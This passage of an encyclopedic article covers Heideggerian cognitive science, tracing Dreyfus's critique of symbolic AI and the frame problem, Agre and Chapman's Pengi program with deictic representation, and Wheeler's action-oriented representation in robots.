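# Heideggerian cognitive science and AI: Phil Agre, Michael Wheeler and John Haugeland

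## Heidegger's account of everyday action and the problem it posed for AI

Heideggerian cognitive science is research that draws on the work of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) to explain intelligent behaviour, and in some cases to build machines that show it. His main book, *Being and Time*, is about what it means for anything to be. It appeared in 1927, about twenty years before the first programmable digital computers. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus brought Heidegger's ideas to AI, arguing from the 1960s onward that the field had misunderstood intelligence and that Heidegger showed why. Phil Agre, Michael Wheeler and John Haugeland later put the same philosophy to constructive use. Heidegger described how people deal with ordinary things, and his stock example was a hammer.

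### The hammer in use, broken and inspected

A carpenter driving nails attends to the roof she is building, and as long as the work goes well she notices neither the hammer nor herself as a person holding one. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger calls a thing ready-to-hand when we meet it this way, as something for a task, without noticing it as an object. He thought that using a hammer brings us closer to what it is than any amount of looking, because readiness-to-hand is not one of its visible features. The tool has to "withdraw", as he puts it, while we are occupied with the thing we are making. Hammering is not mindless, however, because practical activity has its own kind of sight, which he calls circumspection, and this keeps each blow fitted to the job.

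If the head comes loose, the hammer becomes un-ready-to-hand, and the carpenter has to attend to it. Heidegger uses the same word for a tool that is missing and for a thing that gets in the way of the work. If the nails run out, even a sound hammer is useless, and she notices it for the first time that day. In both cases she still sees the hammer as equipment, not yet as a lump of steel and wood with a certain mass. The loose head is a problem for her work on the roof, so she wedges it or borrows another hammer.

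Someone who weighs a hammer on a scale and writes down the reading meets it as present-at-hand, an object with properties, considered apart from any job. Heidegger contrasts this with using the hammer by considering the remark that it is heavy. To someone working with the hammer, the remark means that it will be hard to handle. In a physics lesson, it means that the hammer has weight, presses on whatever lies under it and falls when the support is removed. The physicist's hammer cannot be *too* heavy, because it is no longer being considered in relation to a task.

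Descartes treated the inspected object as basic and meaning as something the mind adds. Heidegger reversed the order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* (2011) explains, he held that we start with things that already have uses and arrive at neutral objects by stripping those uses away. His reason is that what a hammer is depends on much besides the hammer. The hammer is for hammering, which is for fastening, which is for keeping out bad weather, which is for the sake of somebody's shelter. Nails, planks and ladders belong to the same network, and he calls this kind of network a world.

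The somebody at the end of the chain is Dasein, Heidegger's word for the kind of being that humans have. He distinguishes Dasein from everything else because its own existence is an issue for it. A carpenter, for example, has to go on being a carpenter or stop, and even drifting along settles the matter. Dasein's basic condition is being-in-the-world, where "in" means something close to dwelling, the way a person is in a house she can cross in the dark, rather than the way a hammer is in a drawer. Heidegger calls the whole structure care, by which he means that Dasein finds itself in a situation that already matters to it and pursues some possibilities at the expense of others. Care in this sense does not rank handiwork above thought, since a person who only contemplates an object is caring no less than one who goes into politics or takes a rest.

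Readers disagree about how far Heidegger's account allows for representations, which are inner states that stand for something and guide what a system does. Dreyfus thought that skilled use involves no representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Christensen, who thinks Heidegger denied only that our access to the world is always theoretical, so that it could still involve practical representations. It also reports an objection from Cappuccio and Wheeler that perfectly smooth use is an ideal, and that real skilled work nearly always includes small hitches and some background awareness of one's own body. If they are right, most of everyday life is closer to the un-ready-to-hand than the example of the untroubled carpenter suggests.

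### Symbolic AI and the planning view

From the 1960s to the 1980s most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, which reasons by applying rules to explicit symbols. Haugeland named it "Good Old-Fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in 1985. According to Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, it assumes that intelligence is information processing and that a system must hold its information in internal representations. These representations are symbols that, like words, do not resemble what they stand for, and formal rules operate on them by their form alone. A computer can therefore process the symbol "dog" without understanding what a dog is. Confidence was high, and in 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years computers would be able to do any task a human could.

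Under these assumptions, a robot that has to hang a picture starts with a world model, a set of sentences stating where the hammer, the nail and the picture are. Its program uses this model and rules about the effects of each action to compute a plan: go to the bench, grasp the hammer, go to the wall, and so on until the predicted state of the world matches the goal. The motors then execute the plan. Welchman (2008), in *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, a review of Wheeler's book of that name, points out how close this is to Descartes, in that thinking runs on one set of principles, the physical world runs on another, and a body carries out the instructions.

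In *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), Agre traces AI's plan-based account of action to a work of psychology, *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). In it, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram explained organised behaviour in terms of Plans, each made up of smaller Plans, down to single muscle movements. They held that a Plan was essentially a computer program. AI researchers went on to study in detail how a machine could construct plans, but they mostly treated executing a plan as no harder than running a program.

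Agre also uses Heidegger to explain why this view of life seems so natural. Trouble gets our attention, so we remember the loose hammer head and forget the thousand blows before it. In retrospect, life looks like a series of problems that call for thought, even though most of it is routine. Agre grants that explaining where the idea came from does not prove it false. The case against it has to come from the difficulties planning ran into, of which the frame problem is the most famous.

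### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969 as a difficulty in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a small example. A program has one rule that painting an object gives it the new colour, and another that moving an object gives it the new position. A red object is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the program can prove only that it is in the garden, because its rules don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

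The programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. Logicians call these rules frame axioms. With M actions and N properties, the programmer needs almost M × N of them, so a robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need close to 100,000 rules for what doesn't change. It would be better to have a single default rule that nothing changes unless there is some reason to think it does. Classical logic cannot express this default, because adding a premise in classical logic never removes a conclusion, whereas a default must allow for exceptions, such as when somebody moves the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new premises can cancel old conclusions, and with these they have more or less solved the logical problem.

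Dreyfus and Wheeler use the term more broadly, for the problem of how a system finds what is relevant when its situation changes, without checking every fact it has stored. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the position of the cup changes, as does that of any spoon resting in it, but the room temperature does not. A robot with a handful of facts can check them all after every action, but one with anything like human knowledge cannot. Restricting the check to relevant facts does not help, because relevance shifts with the task. For a robot making tea, it matters that the cup is now ready for the teapot, while for one cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is bare.

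In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) regards such wider versions as only superficially related to the original. That is a fair objection to the shared name, but the wider question does not depend on the logical one. A logic of defaults lets a program cope with an exception that somebody has written down, but doesn't help it find which of a million facts bear on making tea. From here on, "frame problem" means the question about relevance.

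### Dreyfus's argument

Dreyfus was teaching at MIT in the 1960s when students from its AI Laboratory told him they were succeeding where philosophers had failed. The RAND Corporation then hired him to evaluate the work of Simon and Allen Newell. His report, released in 1965 over their objections, grew into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian* (2007), Dreyfus says the AI researchers had unknowingly turned old rationalist philosophy into a research programme and inherited its failures.

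Marvin Minsky, who headed the MIT lab, proposed to deal with relevance using "frames", a separate use of the word. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a birthday party, and lists the facts that normally matter in it, with default values for anything unmentioned. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, recalled a story from the research of the time that illustrates the purpose of frames. It is Jack's birthday, and Janet wants to buy him a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and will make her take it back. A small child understands that "it" is the new kite. A program using a birthday frame with an entry about duplicate presents might also interpret "it" correctly.

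But the program has to select the birthday frame first. If it looks for cake, wrapped parcels and children, it can find all of them in a bakery in December. So it needs a way to determine which features are relevant to identifying the scene, and on Minsky's approach that means a further frame for recognising birthday parties. That frame also applies only in some circumstances, and the program needs yet another frame to recognise them. Brey finds the same pattern in rules for language. A rule that "hot" means spicy when the text is about spicy food will fail for a text about a Mexican dish straight from the oven, so the program needs another rule for when to apply the first, and that rule will have exceptions too. The worry predates Minsky's proposal. Dreyfus's RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, already had headings on infinite regress and on the circularity of context.

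A defender of symbolic AI can reply that the regress stops at cues simple enough to need no further interpretation and, as Drew McDermott argued, that people misread situations too. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher with no attachment to Heidegger, answered that a cut-off is useful only if something determines where to make it, which is the relevance problem again. Fodor seems right, but the regress threatens only a system that identifies what is relevant by applying explicit descriptions to features it has already selected. A system might pick up relevance in some other way, and both Agre and Wheeler looked for one.

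Dreyfus took another argument from Heidegger's criticism of Descartes. Minsky expected that a few million facts about objects, including their functions, would give a machine common sense. But if a programmer describes a hammer by its mass and shape and adds that its function is hammering, the description still leaves out how hammers go with nails, what people build with them and why, and the skill of swinging one. If the programmer adds these as further facts, the machine has the same difficulty telling which facts matter now.

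This argument is weaker than the regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Heidegger's version incomplete at best. A hammer's function might be a property it has only in certain settings, and the number of links between tools would make the list very long but not impossible to write. Dreyfus answered that using a hammer is knowing *how*, that any list is knowing *that*, and that know-how does not reduce to facts. Not every philosopher accepts the last step. An objection Welchman raises against Wheeler also applies here. Speaking one's own language feels as smooth as hammering, but linguists have had some success in explaining it by unconscious rules and representations, so how a skill feels does not settle what mechanism produces it.

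### The MIT lab after 1986

For two decades the MIT lab had little interest in these ideas. In March 1986 several graduate students invited Dreyfus to speak there, and Patrick Winston, then the director, allowed it. In his talk, "Why AI Researchers should study *Being and Time*", Dreyfus repeated the claim of his 1972 book that the meaningful things we live among are the world itself, not a model of it in the mind or brain. Terry Winograd, whose block-moving program SHRDLU had been a showpiece of symbolic AI, later noted the irony that a lab once so hostile had become a cradle of "Heideggerian AI".

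Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who denied taking his ideas from Heidegger, argued in a paper that same year against building robots that plan from an internal description of the world. His own robots used the world as its own model by continually consulting their sensors, so they had no description that could go out of date. Dreyfus thought this was an important advance, but objected that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and so sidestepped the frame problem.

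Agre, then a doctoral student at the lab, acknowledged Heidegger openly. Dreyfus says the discussion after his talk led to Pengi, the game-playing program that Agre wrote with David Chapman. Agre credits other sources too, and his view of action draws on the anthropologically minded work of Lucy Suchman and Jean Lave, so the talk was probably one influence among several. Agre wanted to turn AI from reasoning inside the head towards activity in the world. He also wanted a critical technical practice, his name for technical work that examines its own concepts and metaphors as it proceeds.

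In *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), the philosopher Wheeler examines embodied-embedded cognitive science, which explains intelligent behaviour by the interplay of brain, body and environment. He argues that existing work in this field rests on Heideggerian assumptions, mostly unstated, and he tries to state them and make them coherent. Haugeland, also a philosopher, argued that nothing can understand anything unless things matter to it, and that computers did not understand because they did not give a damn.

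Agre builds programs, Wheeler supplies a science with foundations, and Haugeland explains what understanding is, so different evidence counts against each. A program that copes only in a video game is a problem for Agre. Wheeler's foundations depend on whether the laboratories he writes about keep getting results. Haugeland's account is harder to test by building anything, because it concerns what must be true of a machine before its right answers count as understanding.

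## Deictic representation: Agre and Chapman's Pengi

As a doctoral student working on planning, Agre spent a couple of years writing down episodes from his daily life in as much detail as he could remember. He used the word "hassles" for small recurring troubles, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal while he washed the dishes. Agre recalls in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997) that keeping these notes led him further and further from the concepts he had learned in AI.

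### Routine and improvisation

In his thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) argues that everyday activity is almost wholly routine, yet improvised. These claims conflict only if a routine is a stored sequence of steps. Someone who makes tea every morning does much the same things each time because the kettle, the tap and the cups are where they were yesterday. If the milk has run out, she does something else. She is, in Agre's phrase, "continually redeciding what to do", and she usually makes the same decisions because her surroundings are stable. People use plans the way they use a recipe or a friend's directions, which help only someone who can already find her way around a kitchen or a street.

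An agent that decides afresh at every moment has to decide quickly. Agre's first program, RA, moved blocks around in a simulated world, and it saved time by recording the reasons for each conclusion and reusing the conclusion when the same reasons held again. But the simulation supplied names for the blocks, such as A and B, so RA never had to look at a block and work out which one it was. For a robot in a real kitchen, identifying objects could be most of the job, and Agre came to think that much of that work was also pointless.

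### Picking things out by their role

An objective representation gives each individual thing a name that does not depend on who is dealing with it or why. A video game-playing program that uses such representations might call two bees BEE-34 and BEE-35. To apply what it learns about BEE-34 to BEE-35, the program must replace the name with a variable, giving a rule about any bee *x*, and then match *x* to each bee it encounters. It also has to keep track of which bee is which. In Agre's domestic example, a flatmate finishes the corn flakes at night and opens a new box. The program has to register that this morning's box is CFB-137 and not CFB-136, even though the difference does not matter to anyone having breakfast.

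A deictic representation picks out a thing by its relation to the agent and its function in what the agent is doing. Agre writes these representations as hyphenated phrases, like *the-bee-I-am-attacking*. If the player turns from one bee to another, the second becomes the-bee-I-am-attacking, and whatever the player knows about dealing with the-bee-I-am-attacking now applies to it. This requires no variable, because the representation doesn't distinguish the two bees.

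The phrases are labels for human readers, and the agent need not contain any such string of words. A mug is *the-cup-I-am-drinking-from* because of a causal relationship that the drinker maintains by habit. Agre kept his mug on a coaster to his left, looked at it as he reached for it and put it back in the same place. At a crowded dinner table, keeping track of which glass is yours can take some reasoning. Agre rejected the suggestion that a logical language could serve the same purpose if it included a symbol for "I", because such a language can state that my cup is empty but doesn't explain how anyone keeps track of the cup.

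The scheme can also fail in a familiar way. Agre once put his coffee mug on a newspaper to stop it blowing away. A little later he picked up the mug to take a sip, and the pages blew away. He had been treating the mug as two things, a cup and a paperweight, without connecting the two.

In a passage that Dreyfus quotes from *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre calls the proposal a "rough analogy" with Heidegger, in which deictic representation corresponds to the ready-to-hand (the hammer in use) and objective representation to the present-at-hand (the hammer on the scale). An episode in the thesis illustrates the idea. At Oxford he used a terminal on a desk covered with wires, tools and manuals. He worked around them for some time and propped a printout against them. One day he needed room to write, suddenly saw them all as clutter, and shoved them aside. They formed a single object, "the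 clutter", only in relation to what he was trying to do, so an inventory of the desk would have listed the wires and manuals but not the clutter.

### How Pengi plays

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presented a program that used these ideas to play the video game Pengo. Chapman, a fellow student, wrote most of the program, and Agre thanked him for it in his thesis. In the game, the player controls a penguin among bees and ice cubes. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking an ice cube into it, but the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking an ice cube into it. The bees drift towards the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds, so a player who commits to a long sequence of moves usually loses.

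Pengi has a visual system and a central system. The visual system is based on a theory by the vision researcher Shimon Ullman and has about twenty operators, most of which act on a set of six markers. A marker keeps track of a location on the screen and, if placed on a moving object, moves with it. One operator puts a marker on something moving near the penguin, another reports whether the space between two marked objects is clear, and another gives the direction from one marker to another. Agre and Chapman simulated the visual system. Its operators get their answers from the game's data, so Pengi avoids the hard problem of identifying objects in an image.

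The central system consists of several hundred logic gates. On each clock tick, it receives the operators' answers and sends out a joystick move and new requests to the visual system. It has no memory, plan or model of the game world, and its output depends only on its present input. Pengi as a whole does retain a little information between ticks, because the markers stay on their objects and delay lines hold the operators' previous answers for one tick. The gates use those previous answers to link the latest ones to what they refer to.

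In an ordinary attack, marker 0 follows the penguin and marker 1 follows the bee that currently matters. Marker 2 moves among nearby moving objects, and if it lands on a bee closer to the penguin, marker 1 switches to that bee. Marker 3 moves among ice cubes to find a projectile. A cube is suitable if it is not already moving and the space between it and the bee is clear, unless the bee is closer to the cube than the penguin is and is heading for it. The gates then make the penguin move into line, run up to the cube and kick it. They check the conditions on every tick, so the attack stops when the bee flies out of range.

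Pengi's best trick uses two ice cubes against a bee that is not in line with either of them:

1. An operator starts at the nearer cube, moves across the screen in the direction of a possible kick and drops a marker on the first thing it hits. In this way Pengi finds that a second cube would stop the first.
2. The place where the first cube would stop is in line with the bee, so the penguin kicks it. It slides across and stops dead against the second.
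3. There is now a cube in line with the bee and a clear channel between them. The penguin goes round behind the cube and kicks it at the bee.

Pengi makes the last kick because a cube, a bee and a clear channel are in the right arrangement, whereas a conventional planner would make it because it had reached that step of its plan. Pengi would do the same if the cube had been there from the start. If another bee comes too close halfway through, Pengi drops the attack and may return to it later. Agre and Chapman already knew the routine from playing the game, and they wired the gates so that it would occur.

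Agre reported that Pengi played slightly better than he did, which meant it won from time to time. Chapman was an expert player and used tactics too subtle for the two of them to describe, let alone build. When people asked whether Pengi understood what it was doing, Agre answered that it did not, and that no computer had ever understood what it was doing to any significant degree.

### Ginsberg's objection and Blockhead

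In 1989 the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg argued that systems like Pengi could not grow beyond toy problems. His main target was the "universal plan", which specifies an action for every situation an agent could face, and he considered Pengi an approximate one. He reasoned that an agent with *n* on/off sensors can receive 2ⁿ different readings, which is more than a million for twenty sensors. If the agent has two possible actions, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ ways of assigning an action to every reading. There are far fewer small circuits than that, so most of these assignments need a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of sensors, which would make it too large to fit in a head.

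In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the theorem holds for arbitrary assignments, and that the same reasoning would prove vision impossible, since an image has many pixels. Real tasks are not arbitrary, because many readings never occur and many others call for the same response. Pengi's markers also give it some memory, so it is not a pure function from readings to actions.

As a test case, Ginsberg had proposed stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The number of arrangements grows as the factorial of the number of blocks. Chapman took a day to write Blockhead, a program with a central system of 152 gates, and demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. Blockhead copies a model stack from the bottom up. It keeps one marker on the letter to match and puts another on a block with the same letter. It moves a third marker to the top of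 any pile on that block, then moves the pile to the table one block at a time. Then it adds the free block to the copy and moves the first marker up a letter.

Blockhead works because it never registers which blocks are in the pile. A program that describes every block treats each arrangement of the pile as a different situation, but Blockhead treats every block there as a thing to put on the table. This defeats the counting argument as a general proof, but it does not show that such circuits are easy to find. Chapman himself called Blockhead a trivial system for a trivial problem. He also remarked that describing and exploiting the regularities of a task is most of the work of designing a system like Pengi. People had done that work beforehand for both Blockhead and Pengi.

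### Learning with deictic representations

Chapman accepted that Pengi worked in only one domain, did not improve with practice and could not recognize some kinds of new situation. He thought the ability to acquire skills might fix all three problems. Deictic representation seemed well suited to acquiring skills, since what a system learned about one cup should apply to every other cup.

Finney, Gardiol and Oates (2013), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, describe a test of this idea they ran with Leslie Kaelbling around 2002. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from rewards and penalties, to train agents to pick up a green block after clearing away anything on top of it. One agent saw the whole scene, with an arbitrary name for each block. Two deictic agents saw it through a movable focus and a marker, in terms like "the block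 I'm looking at". Adding a block raised the number of possible observations from roughly 10 billion to 3 trillion for the agent with names, but left it at 512 for the simpler deictic agent. The researchers therefore expected the simpler deictic agent to learn faster, with its advantage greatest when the extra block was present.

The deictic agents learned worse than the other agent, and the extra block made their results even worse. They did badly because they could see so little. An agent looking at a red block cannot tell whether the green one is underneath unless it remembers having just looked up from a green block. But a learner has to try random actions, and a random shift of focus makes it lose its place. A longer memory does not always help, because if the agent moved its focus straight from the table to the red block, its history does not show what is underneath. Finney and colleagues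 then changed the actions so that "pick up" always took the top block of the stack in view. After this change, the deictic agents learned as fast as the other agent in the easier setting and slightly faster in the harder one, although in general neither kind found the best strategy.

Their conclusion concerns one family of learning methods, and they suggested others that might do better. Still, the result bears on Agre's claim that a deictic representation depends on habits that keep the agent in touch with the thing. Pengi's wiring supplied those habits, for example by keeping marker 1 on the bee that mattered. The learners had to learn the habits and the task at the same time, and until they had the habits, their observations gave them little information.

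### Dreyfus and Masís on what Pengi lacked

When Dreyfus spoke at MIT in 1986, he took the ready-to-hand to be a class of things, namely equipment. He later came to think that Agre had understood it better than he had then, and described it as "not a what but a for-what". Pengi responds only to functions, whatever fills them. This fits a 1925 lecture course in which Heidegger says that we first meet the "for writing" and the "for going in and out", not a desk and a door.

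Dreyfus nonetheless judged that the program led to a dead end. On his reading of Heidegger, a situation draws a skilled person into acting, and she feels her response making things better or worse. What she learns changes what strikes her as relevant next time. In Pengi, a rule determines the kick, and the programmers had decided in advance everything that could be relevant. Dreyfus concluded that Agre had avoided the frame problem without solving it.

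Pengi's gates test several conditions and can abandon an attack midway, so "A rule dictates the kick" makes it sound cruder than it is. The charge about relevance still holds, and Agre comes close to conceding it in his thesis. The bees in Pengo always follow the same simple procedure. Agre wrote that if they changed their tactics substantially, Pengi would be unable to form the new representations it needed.

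The philosopher Jethro Masís goes further and denies that more learning would help. He admires Agre's criticism of AI, but argues in *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masís 2014, posted to arXiv in December 2025) that the open character of human existence is "not amenable to programming". For Heidegger, people are open in that things can show up for them as meaningful at all. Masís thinks a program can only add another mechanism to the things that show up, so programming the ready-to-hand turns it into something else.

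If this argument is right, it excludes every possible program, and Pengi's skill at the game is irrelevant. But neurons are mechanisms too, so anyone who accepts the argument needs to explain why it excludes circuits and not brains. The argument also does not address Agre's more modest aim, which was to model some of the structure of routine activity, not to build a being with an existence of its own.

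### Agre's own verdict and critical technical practice

Agre found a different fault, which Pengi shares with RA. Both programs see their worlds from above, as if from infinitely far away, and act on them only through a cartoon hand or penguin. A person in a kitchen has less to think about because most of the kitchen is behind her or out of reach. Pengi has no body and no real location, so anything on the screen might matter at any time, and it must constantly hurry to move its markers to the right objects. It can keep track of an individual bee only by following it across the screen, much as RA kept track of a block by its name. Agre concluded that Pengi was not the clear-cut alternative he and Chapman had hoped for, although he did not regard either program as a failure.

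Agre also had trouble arguing for his approach. Colleagues told him that if his ideas were any good, he should write programs that outperformed theirs. When he produced a program, they pointed out that it could be described in the old terms. In his thesis, he had already replied to people who wanted to call Pengi's circuitry a plan and its markers variables, saying that this stretched the words until they were nearly useless. But he later granted that such colleagues were partly right, because people trained in a field carry its habits into whatever they build and can no more shed them all than decide to stop being American and start being Thai. He therefore gave up on a clean break with AI's methods.

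Agre instead proposed critical technical practice. A researcher builds something on the field's current assumptions and, when it gets stuck, asks whether the cause is a temporary technical problem or a mistaken idea. Agre compares this to a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes an assumption by showing that it leads to an impossible result. *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), published after he had left AI for social science, applies the method to his own work. It traces RA's troubles to the way its symbols were connected to the blocks, takes this as a reason to rethink representation, and arrives at deictic representation and Pengi, whose shortcomings it also examines. Agre asks readers to treat the programs as case studies rather than ready-made techniques.

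Agre's method has spread further than the programs. *HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026) applies it to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. Designers usually assume that the user wants a fact and that the passages most similar to the question are the relevant ones. Working with 102,189 articles published in the magazine *Der Spiegel* between 1950 and 1979, the two historians found that a search in the vocabulary of the 1970s returned nothing from the 1950s. They changed the design so that each period contributes a fixed quota of sources and a historian decides which of them go forward for interpretation. They also had a language model rate each passage against the historian's criteria and give its reasons. Its ratings correlated only weakly with similarity (0.275, where 1 is a perfect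 correlation). That figure alone doesn't show which measure is better, since a model supplied the ratings, but the historian can read the reasons and reject them. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann cite Agre for this way of working but use no deictic representation, so the practice evidently doesn't depend on the program that led him to it.

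## Action-oriented representation: Wheeler's Heideggerian cognitive science

Agre tried out Heidegger's ideas by writing programs. Wheeler instead studied robots built by others, most of whom didn't mention Heidegger, and argued that the robots worked because their designers had given up Descartes's picture of the mind. In *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* he offers Heidegger's philosophy as the "conceptual glue" for this research.

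### Descartes in the laboratory

Wheeler finds eight principles in Descartes that he thinks still govern orthodox cognitive science, by which he means symbolic AI and most work on neural networks. Masís (2014), in *Naturalizing Dasein*, lists all eight. On this Cartesian view, a thinker is a subject who faces a world of objects and deals with them through inner representations. Perception is a kind of inference. To act, the thinker retrieves the representations relevant to the situation and reasons from them, in repeated cycles of sensing, representing, planning and moving. The environment is a source of problems and information, and the place where the thinker carries out its plans. The thinker's body and the timing of its thoughts play little part in the explanation.

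Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s, fits this description closely. It took in black-and-white television images, described rooms, doors and walls in formal logic, and used these descriptions to plan before it moved. Wheeler's other main example is David Marr's theory of vision, in which the brain computes the three-dimensional shapes of objects from the light on the retina and leaves their significance to later processing. Wheeler claims that each of the eight principles is either a near-universal assumption or central to the field's best-known work, though not that every researcher accepts all eight.

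Heidegger's carpenter does not fit this picture, because she does not start with a neutral object and then add a use to it. Heidegger makes the same point about hearing. People hear a motorcycle, and it takes an artificial frame of mind to hear a pure noise.

Wheeler thinks that neither this description nor Dreyfus's attack on symbolic AI is enough to change a science. He follows the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists in a crisis abandon a framework only when a credible rival is available. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes from the book, Wheeler says that "the concrete empirical success of a cognitive science with Heideggerian credentials" would vindicate Heidegger. His position is unusually easy to test because it depends on the results of laboratory research.

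### Context built into the mechanism

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes a robot that Barbara Webb built to model how a female cricket finds a mate by his song. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, and she moves towards that side. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, connect the eardrums to her movements, and their activity dies away at a rate that suits the rhythm of the male's song. A sound with the wrong rhythm does not move her. She never has to identify sounds and then decide which matter.

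Heidegger used the word "thrownness" to mean that we always find ourselves already in a situation where things matter. Wheeler thinks the cricket shows how a physical mechanism could make this possible. The female cricket's mechanism works only for finding a mate, so she never has to work out that this is what she is doing. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher objected that contexts belong to whole agents and that Wheeler was looking for them among an agent's parts. Wheeler answered that a mechanism can help explain an agent's sensitivity to context without being that sensitivity. He also argued that routines people learn from their culture could work as the cricket's inherited mechanism does, though this extends the argument far beyond a cricket's response to a single song.

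### Three kinds of action

Wheeler matches each of Heidegger's three ways of meeting things with a kind of mechanism, and Welchman illustrates them with examples from his own day. When Welchman plans the next part of a review with the book closed, he is thinking about things that are not in front of him. These are present-at-hand, and symbolic AI may be a fair model of what he is doing. When he drives to work on his usual route, he is dealing with the ready-to-hand, and a mechanism that links perception directly to movement could be enough. If the road is closed and he has to find another way, he is dealing with the un-ready-to-hand. Wheeler expects the mechanism here to use some representations but still be closely tied to the surroundings.

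Wheeler puts the untroubled drive and the detached planning at opposite ends of a spectrum, with most of life in between. Agre's analogy had no intermediate cases, since he matched his deictic representations with the ready-to-hand.

Wheeler holds that agents use representations when something goes wrong, because an agent can represent a thing only when the agent is at some distance from it. A carpenter absorbed in hammering has no such distance from the hammer. She gains this distance when the head comes loose, though she still sees the hammer in terms of the job.

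Welchman's objection about language targets this step from the experience of a skill to its mechanism. Wheeler says there must be an "intelligible interplay" between the two, and he takes this to rule out unconscious rules as the basis of smooth action. Welchman answers that an explanation by unconscious rules would be perfectly intelligible. This seems right, because although the cricket shows that some skills need no rules, each skill has to be investigated separately.

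### The fly-inspired robot

An action-oriented representation is a temporary inner state that encodes the world as possibilities for a particular action. Wheeler adapted the term from the philosopher Andy Clark. His main example is a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues described in 1992, which had to reach a light without hitting anything on the way. Its main visual system, based partly on a fly's compound eye, detects only motion, so the robot can't see obstacles while it is standing still. It travels in a series of short movements, and each movement prepares the next:

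1. As the robot moves, the edges of objects shift across its field of view. From this shift it builds a "snap map" of the obstacles, which gives their directions from the robot.
2. A separate visual system finds the direction of the light, and a "motor map" combines this with the directions of the obstacles.
3. The robot chooses the heading that is closest to the light and clear of every obstacle. It moves off, and the movement supplies the information for a new snap map.

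An obstacle such as a chair leg would appear on the robot's map only as a direction to avoid. The robot never calculates the obstacle's shape or absolute position. According to Wheeler, these maps are action-oriented in three respects: they serve one kind of action, they are centred on the robot, and they make sense only within the task of getting to the light. The robot doesn't have to represent that task, because everything in it is built for it. By contrast, Shakey's description of a door could be used in many different plans, so Shakey needed some way to determine when the door was relevant.

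The robot fits Heidegger's category of the un-ready-to-hand only loosely. An obstacle is one of Heidegger's examples, but the robot makes a map before every movement, even when nothing is wrong. Welchman adds that Heidegger recognised only two basic ways of being for things other than people, and discussed broken tools mainly because they make the ready-to-hand noticeable. Welchman also points out that this robot is the book's only fully worked example of the kind of mechanism that is supposed to cover most of life.

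### Causes spread over brain, body and world

The robot's movement is part of how it sees. Wheeler calls this causal spread, meaning that the causes of intelligent behaviour lie partly outside the brain or control system. This threatens his account, because if the body and surroundings help produce the behaviour, it is less clear why anyone should explain it by inner representations.

Wheeler replies that a system can still contain representations if it consists of subsystems that communicate. In the robot, the motion detectors produce the snap map, another subsystem uses it to make the motor map, and a third turns the motor map into movement. The maps carry information from one part to the next, however much the robot's movement contributes. Welchman notes that this may be circular, because "information" and "communication" may already presuppose representation. He says Wheeler acknowledges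 the problem but doesn't solve it.

Real brains may not divide neatly into subsystems. Adrian Thompson used an artificial evolutionary process to design a circuit on a silicon chip that already consisted of communicating units. The resulting design bypassed the units and exploited physical properties of the chip that nobody had planned to use. Natural evolution also favours solutions that use few resources, so Welchman thinks brains may lack clear subsystems too. Thompson's result shows that evolution can bypass such units even when they are available, though one chip cannot establish how brains work.

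Wheeler accepts that some systems work without representations. He discusses GasNets, artificial neural networks whose units release simulated chemicals that spread through the network and change how the units respond. Each part's role depends on many others and keeps changing, which Clark calls continuous reciprocal causation. The more of it there is, the harder it is to pick out one part and explain what it represents. Early analysis suggested that some GasNets alternate between phases with distinct subsystems and phases without them, so a single system might use representations only some of the time.

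### Dreyfus's objection and Freeman's rabbits

In his 2007 review, Dreyfus called Wheeler's approach "pseudo Heideggerian". Wheeler had described the frame problem as finding the relevant beliefs among all those a system has. Dreyfus replaced "beliefs" with "representations" and asked how Wheeler's system would know which of its action-oriented representations were relevant. He thought that people don't face this problem because everything they do, including repairs, rests on a familiarity with the world that involves no representations. A teacher, for example, ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom, pays attention to the writing on the board and opens a window when the room gets too warm. Past experience has changed how the room looks to her, so she has no store of facts to search.

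Dreyfus found a possible mechanism in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied the brains of active rabbits. When a hungry rabbit sniffs out food, connections strengthen between neurons that fire together in its olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives smells. When the rabbit later meets a similar smell, the whole bulb becomes active and then settles into a particular pattern, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Freeman calls this pattern an attractor. He found that every neuron in the bulb takes part in every such pattern, so the rabbit has no separate group of neurons for detecting carrots.

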